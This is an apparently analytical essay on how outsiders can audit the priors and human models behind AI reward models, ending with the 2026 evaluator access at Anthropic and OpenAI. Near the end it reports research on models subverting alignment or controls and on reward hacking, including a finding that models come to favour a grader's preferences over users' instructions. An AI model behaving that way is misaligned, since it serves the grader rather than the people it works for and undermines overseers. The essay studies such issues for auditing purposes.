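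Chatbot Arena also suits the test unusually well because it compares the same models repeatedly. Preference data for training usually contain only one pair of answers per question, so there is no cycle to check. An auditor would have to collect a third answer and many more votes. Detecting the discrepancy of 0.5 in Xing's example at twice its standard error would take about 200 votes on each of the three pairs for a single question.

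### Why passing is not enough

A reward model can pass the cycle test and still be wrong. Suppose people pay full attention to every question but also like familiar formatting. Answer A is correct and worth 1. Answer B is wrong and worth 0, but its layout adds 2 to its appeal in every comparison. Scores of 1 for A and 2 for B fit the log-odds perfectly, and would still fit however many other answers we added. Xing proves that any default tendency that adds a fixed amount to each answer in this way passes the test.

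For any proposed values and levels of attention, some set of default tendencies reproduces the observed votes exactly. In the three-answer example, suppose A is worth 0, B is worth 1 and C is worth 2, with β at 0.1 throughout. Default tendencies that favour A over B by 0.2, A over C by 0.3 and B over C by 0.6 again give log-odds of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. This is closely related to Armstrong and Mindermann's result that any reward function fits any behaviour.

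More votes of the same kind only measure the log-odds more precisely. A prior doesn't solve the problem either, since votes can't change the odds between explanations that fit them equally well. If we rule out default tendencies altogether, any proposed values must agree with every majority. This is enough to rank A above B above C in the example, but the sizes of the differences remain unknown.

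Evidence other than the votes can help test these assumptions. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle, so the right answer was known. The choices carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while response times carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging angles differs from judging a language model's answers, but annotation platforms typically record response times and could release them.

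An auditor could also directly vary how much attention annotators pay. In the medical example, the auditor could show some annotators a note asking them to check the dose. If the share who choose the safe answer rises from 57 percent to 90 percent, the original votes understated the difference between the answers. This test requires the auditor to already suspect a problem with the dose.

### Inferring what a language model is trained to do

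The Alignment Auditor, a framework that Bou and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses the Bradley–Terry model differently. It compares a language model before and after alignment training and tries to infer the reward function behind the change. For each prompt, the method takes one continuation from each version and treats the trained version's text as the preferred one. The reward is a weighted sum of unlabelled internal features, with a bell-curve prior on each weight.

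The audit has three stages. First, the auditor computes an approximate posterior over the weights. Second, the auditor examines the uncertainty in that posterior, partly by feeding in the data over five rounds and using each round's posterior as the next round's prior. Third, the auditor retrains the original model with the average inferred reward and checks whether it then behaves like the version under audit.

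Bou and colleagues tested this on seven models from the Pythia, SmolLM and Llama families, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models to avoid toxic text, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew what reward the method should infer. The inferred reward scored the trained model's text higher in 75 percent of pairs for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77 percent for the 8-billion-parameter one. On a second task, helpfulness, the figures were 72.5 and 72.9 percent.

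### A posterior that has to narrow

The first audit signal is how much the posterior narrows from round to round. Bou and colleagues take narrowing as evidence that the data are reducing the ambiguity between reward functions, and say that a wider posterior would indicate conflicting data or a misspecified reward. However, the design of their method makes a wider posterior almost impossible.

The method picks the bell curve that maximises a standard objective, which rewards fitting the data and staying close to the previous round's posterior. At the maximum, the objective's derivative with respect to the variance v of each weight must be zero. That gives

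1/v(new) = 1/v(old) + β² · Σ E[p(1 − p)] · (Δφ)²

where the sum runs over the pairs of texts, Δφ is how much a pair differs on the feature and p is the predicted probability that the trained model's text wins. The expectation E is over the new posterior, and β is the fixed rationality parameter, which the paper calls α. Every term in the sum is zero or positive. The precision, 1/v, therefore can't fall, whatever the data look like. If the posterior did widen, that would mean that the optimisation hadn't finished.

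Suppose the reward depends on one feature, whose weight has a prior variance of 1, and the data are choices between 100 pairs of texts that differ by 1 on that feature. If the person or model choosing has a true weight of 2 and picks the text with more of the feature 88 times, the variance falls to about 0.08. If the choices are coin flips that split evenly, it falls to about 0.04. Random choices narrow the posterior more because they keep the estimated weight near zero, where p(1 − p) is largest. Narrowing alone is therefore weak evidence that the inferred reward is right, as was the office machine's near-certainty about coffee.

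One of the paper's own comparisons also supports this. For the Llama model with 1 billion parameters, five rounds gave a far narrower posterior than one round. The logarithm of its volume, measured by the determinant of the covariance matrix, fell from −196 to −897. Accuracy on pairs fell from 76.0 to 75.2 percent, while the score for telling toxic from non-toxic single texts rose from 0.80 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. But exact Bayesian inference reaches the same posterior whether the same data arrive in one batch or five, so unless the single round used less data, the extra narrowing must come from the approximation.

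### Checks that could fail

A second signal is weaker than it looks. Uncertainty about a text's reward correlated almost perfectly (0.989) with the text's distance from the training data. With a linear reward, the variance is the sum of each squared feature times the variance of its weight, so it grows automatically as the features move away from their average, and a posterior fitted to preferences decided by coin toss would probably show much the same pattern.

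The test with irrelevant keywords is more informative. Bou and colleagues inserted such keywords into prompts and tested how well the uncertainty in the reward distinguished the resulting texts from ordinary ones. It scored 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance, while the toxicity classifier scored below 0.6. The test could have failed if the keywords had hardly changed the features. The result shows that the method can detect unusual text, but not that it has found the right reward for ordinary text.

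A preference model can fail a test of accuracy on new pairs, and it can also fail a test of calibration, which is whether events given a 75 percent probability happen 75 percent of the time. The Brier score, which reflects both accuracy and calibration, is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. The paper reports an accuracy of 75.2 percent and a Brier score of 0.053. However, each wrongly ranked pair adds at least 0.25 to the total before averaging, so an accuracy of 75.2 percent implies a Brier score of at least 0.062. Both reported figures can be right only if they refer to different pairs or use different definitions of the correct answer.

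The third stage is the most demanding check, and the first round's reward failed it. A model trained with that reward avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from the second round on, the model wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. The posterior had already narrowed in the first round, so checking for narrowing would not have caught the failure.

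Bou and colleagues judge this stage by comparing it with training on the true reward, which an auditor of a commercial model won't have unless the company supplies it. The auditor could still compare the retrained model with the audited model, but only on behaviour someone has thought to measure, so a reward that reproduces a fall in toxicity may fail to capture everything else the company trained for.

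### Can a person read the priors in Bayesian reward models?

Some researchers now put explicit priors into the reward models used for training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) score each answer on a set of factors. They multiply how strongly each factor appears in the answer by how much that factor counts in general, then add up the results. Both quantities have Gamma priors, which allow no negative values and here favour values near zero. They use the Bradley–Terry model to relate the scores to people's choices.

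The prior implies that people's preferences depend on only a few factors for any one answer, and only a few overall. It also implies that no factor can count against an answer, so an insult can lower the score only by weakening a good factor. This last assumption seems questionable. But the prior doesn't specify which factors matter, because the network learns them from the data.

Duan and colleagues expect sparsity to suppress misleading cues such as answer length, and report that the method substantially reduces the exploitation of flaws in the reward. But a prior that favours a few factors will tend to keep whichever ones best predict annotators' choices. If annotators consistently prefer longer answers, length could be one of those factors. The developer also sets the prior's weight by hand, as in QVIRL.

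Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, use an explicit prior. Before the reward model receives any evidence, every probability from 0 to 1 that people prefer one answer to the other is equally likely. This flat prior replaces the true one, which would depend on the question and the answers and which they describe as intractable. The flat prior contains no information about what people value, and they suggest that votes from several preference models, or simulated people, could supply a more informative one.

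In this system the user's examples matter far more than the written prior. The user shows the reward model a few pairs of answers with the preferred one marked, and the model applies the same standard to new pairs. With 32 examples that favoured safe answers, it chose the safe answer in 89.4 percent of cases on a safety benchmark. With 32 that favoured harmful answers, it chose the harmful one in 88.4 percent. With only one example, the figures were 68.9 and 54.8 percent. This tilt towards safety isn't in the flat prior and probably comes from the training data. Hong, Tang and Wang recommend restricting access to unsafe examples. An auditor would need to see the examples in use, since the same prior and trained network can favour either kind of answer.

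## How a stated prior can be checked, and by whom

A prior such as "every probability is equally likely" is easy to read, but working out what it implies may take a computer. Bayesian statisticians have standard ways of doing this, and most of them also work for priors over preferences. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) argue that a prior can generally be understood only together with the likelihood, which here means the human model.

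Their main example is a study reporting that beautiful parents have more daughters. In a survey of about 3,000 people, the share of girls was 8 percentage points higher among the children of the most attractive parents, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Under a flat prior on the difference, the probability that attractive parents are more likely to have girls is 99.2 percent. But the known differences in the share of girls at birth between groups of parents are about half a point or less. With a bell-curve prior whose standard deviation is a tenth of a point, the best estimate drops from 8 points to 0.007. The flat prior would have done no harm if real differences were five points or more, because 3,000 people are enough to measure those.

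Gelman and colleagues also discuss models in which the data determine only a combination of two quantities. They recommend stating a prior directly for what the data do not determine. In the two-city example, the designer would state a prior for the difference between the value of a river view and the value of a new surface, instead of letting it follow from two separate priors that nobody had compared.

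### Five checks, from cheapest to most expensive

An auditor would probably start with the checks that need no data about people.

| Check | Question it answers | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Prior predictive check | How would people behave if the prior and the human model were true? | Whether real people behave that way |
| Sensitivity analysis | Would another reasonable prior change the decision? | Which prior is right |
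| Calibration on simulated people | Does the program compute the posterior correctly? | How it copes with people who don't fit the human model |
| Posterior predictive check | Does the fitted model reproduce what people did? | Whether it has separated wants from mistakes |
| Trial in a new environment | Does the system choose well where people will use it? | How it does in places nobody tried |

### What a vague prior implies about people

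Suppose a designer has no idea which of two options a person prefers, and so gives the log-odds of choosing the first option a bell-curve prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10, N(0,10²), and describes it as vague. For a prior predictive check, an auditor draws a few thousand values x from this prior, converts each to a probability of choosing the first option, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and treats each probability as one simulated person. The table compares these simulated people with people drawn from a prior with a standard deviation of 1.

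| Simulated people who | Standard deviation 10 | Standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| choose one of the options more than 95% of the time | 77% | 0.3% |
| choose one of the options more than 99.9% of the time | 49% | almost none |
| choose each option between 40% and 60% of the time | 3% | 31% |
| make the same choice 20 times in a row | 72% | 1% |

The vague prior is therefore a strong claim that most people are almost certain which option they want. A designer who wanted every probability to be about equally likely would need a standard deviation of roughly 1.8. Gelman and colleagues give a similar example from logistic regression, where a prior that rules out small standard deviations pushes every inferred probability towards 0 or 1. They argue that such a distribution isn't really a prior for that problem.

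The problem is harder to see when the prior is spread over many weights. Suppose a designer gives each of the taxi study's 22 weights a modest N(0,1) prior, and two routes differ by one unit on every feature. The difference in reward between the routes then has a standard deviation of about 4.7. With β at 2, 75 percent of simulated drivers take one route or the other more than 95 percent of the time. With β at 0.2, only 0.2 percent do. The prior alone doesn't show which population the designer has assumed, and checking the weights one at a time would not reveal either.

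Somebody still has to decide whether the simulated people are believable, and a survey can help. If 200 people each choose 20 times between the same two options, the wide prior predicts that about 144 of them will never switch, and the narrow one predicts about 3. Which prior fits better also depends on the options. The narrow prior seems closer to the truth for a choice between tea and coffee, but the wide one seems closer for a choice between coffee and bleach.

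### Changing the prior and simulating the people

How much the choice of prior matters depends on the data. Gelman and colleagues illustrate this with 75 yes-or-no observations, which we can treat as one person's 75 choices between two options. If the person takes the first option 40 times, the wide and narrow priors both give an estimated log-odds of about 0.13. If the person takes it all 75 times, the wide prior gives about 11, or odds of roughly 70,000 to 1, and the narrow prior gives about 3.2, or odds of 25 to 1. A machine weighing this preference against another may act quite differently on those two estimates. An auditor should therefore repeat the sensitivity analysis whenever new data arrive, especially for people who always choose the same option.

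Gelman and colleagues warn that comparing priors by marginal likelihood, the probability each prior gave the data beforehand, can mislead. When the data are informative, widening a prior's standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 has no appreciable effect on the inference but lowers the marginal likelihood by a factor of about ten. A builder's prior could lose such a comparison because of a setting that makes no difference to what the machine does.

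An auditor can test the builder's computation by checking its calibration on simulated people. The auditor draws wants from the prior, simulates behaviour with the human model, runs the builder's program on that behaviour and checks whether its intervals contain the true wants as often as they should. This test showed AVRIL to be badly overconfident. A program that passes may still fail with real people, because the simulated people all fit the builder's assumptions.

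### Comparing the model with what people did

Once there are data, the auditor can check whether they are surprising under the prior. Suppose a designer assumes that 10 percent of drivers want road A and that β is 2. About 20 in 100 drivers should then take road A on a given day. If 50 do, the result is more than seven standard deviations from the prediction, so something in the model is wrong.

The auditor can't tell from the trips alone whether the prior is wrong. A builder could keep the prior and explain the result by setting β to zero, which makes 50 exactly the expected number. More generally, an auditor can't test every assumption about what counts as a mistake by observing behaviour. Asking drivers which road they want would help decide between the two explanations, if we assume they usually answer truthfully.

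In a posterior predictive check, the auditor does the same with the fitted model, simulating new behaviour from the posterior and comparing it with the record or, better, with choices the builder held back from the fitting. The check can detect differences only in what the auditor chooses to compare. In the office example, the fitted machine reproduced the share of coffee days perfectly, and its error showed only when someone looked at the temperature.

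For the last check, the auditor tests the system in a place where features that used to occur together no longer do, such as the second city in the river-view example. The auditor also needs a measure of success that doesn't come from the inferred reward function, because otherwise the system would be judged by its own inference. Asking the drivers afterwards whether they got the road they wanted is slow, but the first four checks can't replace it.

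### How drug regulators review priors

Outsiders already review priors in medicine. Companies that test drugs sometimes use Bayesian methods to combine a new trial with earlier evidence. For example, the main analysis of the final trial of Rebyota, a treatment to prevent a gut infection from recurring, used data from an earlier trial. The US Food and Drug Administration approved Rebyota in 2022.

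FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) sets out what the agency expects from such analyses. The draft is not legally binding. According to Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, its main message is that sponsors may use Bayesian methods but have to justify their designs with explicit success criteria, thoughtful priors and simulations. The left column of the table summarises FDA's main recommendations, and the right column translates them for a builder who infers rewards.

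| What FDA recommends to sponsors | An equivalent for reward inference |
|---|---|
| Fix the prior and the criterion for success before the trial | Publish the prior before collecting people's choices |
| Describe the sources behind the prior, those left out and why, and any evidence that suggests scepticism | Name the surveys, users or texts behind the prior, and those left out |
| Describe what the prior implies for other quantities of interest | Report how often simulated people would choose each option |
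| Simulate cases in which the data conflict with the prior | Simulate people whose wants are rare under the prior |
| Plan analyses with other reasonable priors and report the results | Report which decisions change under other priors |
| Provide the code, software versions and random seeds | The same |

The trial counts as a success if, after it ends, the probability that the drug's benefit exceeds a stated threshold is higher than a second stated figure. The sponsor has to justify both numbers.

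The FDA also asks sponsors to measure the prior's influence. One measure is the effective sample size, the number of patients who would provide as much information as the prior does. For preferences, we could count observed choices instead of patients. In the two-road example, a prior of 0.1 for "wants A" carries as much weight as about 1.1 trips when β is 2 and about 4.4 trips when β is 0.5. A driver can understand and dispute such a figure more easily than a formula.

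It also helps to separate two kinds of prior. Sponsors analyze the trial data with the analysis prior, but they draw the simulated truths from various design priors, including pessimistic ones. A machine with an analysis prior of 0.1 for "wants A" recommends road B after a single trip, whichever road the driver took. If 10 percent of drivers want A, it is right for 90 percent of all drivers. A machine with an even prior recommends the road the driver took and is right for 88 percent. If half of all drivers want A, the first machine is right for only 50 percent, while the second is still right for 88. The 0.1 prior therefore gains two percentage points of accuracy if it is correct and loses 38 if half of drivers want A.

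The guidance discusses at length how sponsors can apply evidence from one group of people to another, such as by using trials in adults to form a prior for children. FDA warns that if the adult results were given full weight, they alone would already meet the usual criteria for success and would often overwhelm whatever the trial in children found. Sponsors can discount the earlier evidence by a fixed amount or by an amount that depends on how well the new data agree with it.

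A mixture prior is one way to do the latter, though the builder still has to justify the probability assigned to each possibility. Suppose 10 percent of drivers in one city want road A. A builder moving to a new city assigns an 80 percent probability that the same figure applies there and a 20 percent probability that half the drivers want A. If five of the first ten drivers take A, the probability that the 10 percent figure applies falls to 28 percent (with β at 2).

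### Where the comparison with drug trials fails

Doctors can count how many patients get the infection again, so the trial measures the quantity that the prior is about. If the trial is large enough, its results will conflict with a bad prior. But there is no agreed way to measure how much a person values honesty or a quiet street. Some quantities the FDA asks for, such as the probability that a trial leads to the correct decision, can be simulated for preferences, but outside the simulation there may be no accepted correct decision to compare with.

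Drug trials involve value judgements too. Someone has to choose how much benefit is enough, and the FDA allows this choice to reflect how serious the disease is and how harmful it would be to approve a useless drug. But the sponsor and the agency can discuss that threshold as a number before anyone knows the result. A preference prior puts the value judgements into the quantity under study, where they are harder to isolate.

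Although its guidance isn't binding, FDA can also withhold approval from a drug if the sponsor can't justify a prior. AI auditors lack that power, and no agency appears to have a comparable say over priors about human preferences. For narrow systems, a large customer could play part of that role. For example, a city buying route-planning software could refuse to sign until the supplier had filled in the right-hand column of the table. The city would need a statistician to run the checks and some drivers to say whether the simulated drivers resemble them.

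### Documents for reward builders

Several papers propose that builders document what their systems optimise. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) suggests a Reward Report, which designers would write in advance so that they, regulators and other affected people could discuss the choice of reward. The report builds on earlier model cards, which describe trained models, and datasheets, which describe datasets, by covering the third basic element of machine learning, the optimisation problem. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops the proposal.

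*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) describes the form as having six sections. One covers what the designers intend to optimise, how they will measure performance and how the system might fail. Another covers which outside bodies the system will deal with and how it will remain accountable to them. Designers are supposed to keep assessing the system after release, which is useful for checking assumptions about people because a prior that fits the first users may not fit later ones.

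A Reward Report would meet the first condition for an audit, that the builder has written the assumption down. Whether it meets the others depends on how specific the answers are. "We optimise for user satisfaction" would fill the space on the form but give an auditor nothing to test. In their 2023 paper, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick also set out lines of inquiry about reward models, and research since then suggests some specific questions for the people who build them:

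- What instructions did annotators get, and could they say that two answers were impossible to compare?
- Which language model did the reward model start from, and do the scores change with a different one?
- Whose choices did the builder discount as mistakes, and who decided that they were mistakes?
- Has anyone tested the human model on people whose goals the experimenters knew?
- How often would simulated people choose one answer more than 95 percent of the time?

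The builder can answer most of these questions in a paragraph each, without releasing the model. The last can be hard to answer for a reward model with no stated prior, but an auditor would learn something from that difficulty too.

### Constitutions and model specifications

AI companies also state assumptions about values in ordinary language. Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave and why, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec with a similar purpose. Many more people can read these documents than can read a prior over weights. For example, a nurse can dispute a sentence about medical advice without a statistician's help.

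A prior stated only in words doesn't fix any probabilities. Suppose a document says that users usually prefer an honest answer to a flattering one. One builder takes "usually" to mean 60 percent of the time and another takes it to mean 99 percent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward between the two answers is then 0.4 for the first builder and 4.6 for the second. The second builder's system will stay honest in many cases where other considerations outweigh honesty in the first builder's system, although both builders have followed the text.

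A survey can provide evidence against a prior, but not against most sentences in a constitution. A rule that a model should be honest, for example, is about how the model ought to behave, so it would stand even if most users preferred flattery. An auditor can test whether the model follows the rule but can't use data about users to refute it, or to refute a normative assumption about which choices are mistakes.

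An auditor could run something like a prior predictive check on these documents by giving a hundred readers the same difficult case and asking what the text requires. If nearly all of them agree, the text settles the case. If they split evenly, whoever turned the text into training data settled it, and the auditor needs to see that data. A company could also publish both a sentence for general readers and a figure or set of worked cases for anyone who wants to check how strongly the company means it.

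### What outside evaluators examined in late 2026

Some outsiders now have enough access to run checks of this kind. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, were getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

METR used its access to study how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster, though the evaluators could still publish their main conclusions about risk. In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the catastrophic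 risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) dealt with a subject closer to human preferences. However, the review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, because METR had agreed to do it before the new access began. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

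OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations that will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Their questions include whether training rewards such behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training.

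The terms limit what these evaluators can see and publish. Transluce will work with at least one internal model but may not publish results about it, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for further access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships.

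None of the published plans includes a review of the assumptions about people behind the reward. The evaluators mainly ask how models behave, whether anyone would notice bad behaviour and how much risk follows. Apollo Research's question about training comes closest to such a review, because a team can't answer it without looking at what training rewarded. Apollo says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over the user's instructions. This is evidence that the graded preferences differ from the intended ones, but it doesn't show which assumption about people caused the difference.

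Assessors might have enough access for a fuller review. OpenAI's announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, mentions source code, training data and discussions with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. With these, an assessor could read the annotators' instructions, rebuild the reward model on a different starting model, or collect the repeated comparisons that the cycle test requires. Anthropic gives two reasons for withholding information: malicious actors could use it, and it may be commercially sensitive. Much of the result seems safe to publish, since the wording of a question to annotators hardly seems dangerous.

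No leading developer appears to publish a prior over human preferences. The standard training method doesn't require one, so developers may have none to release. The nearest equivalent an evaluator could request would be the starting model, the strength of the penalty for moving away from it, and the comparisons that trained the reward model. An evaluator could simulate people from a stated prior with a few lines of code, but working out what those three things together imply about people would take a research project.
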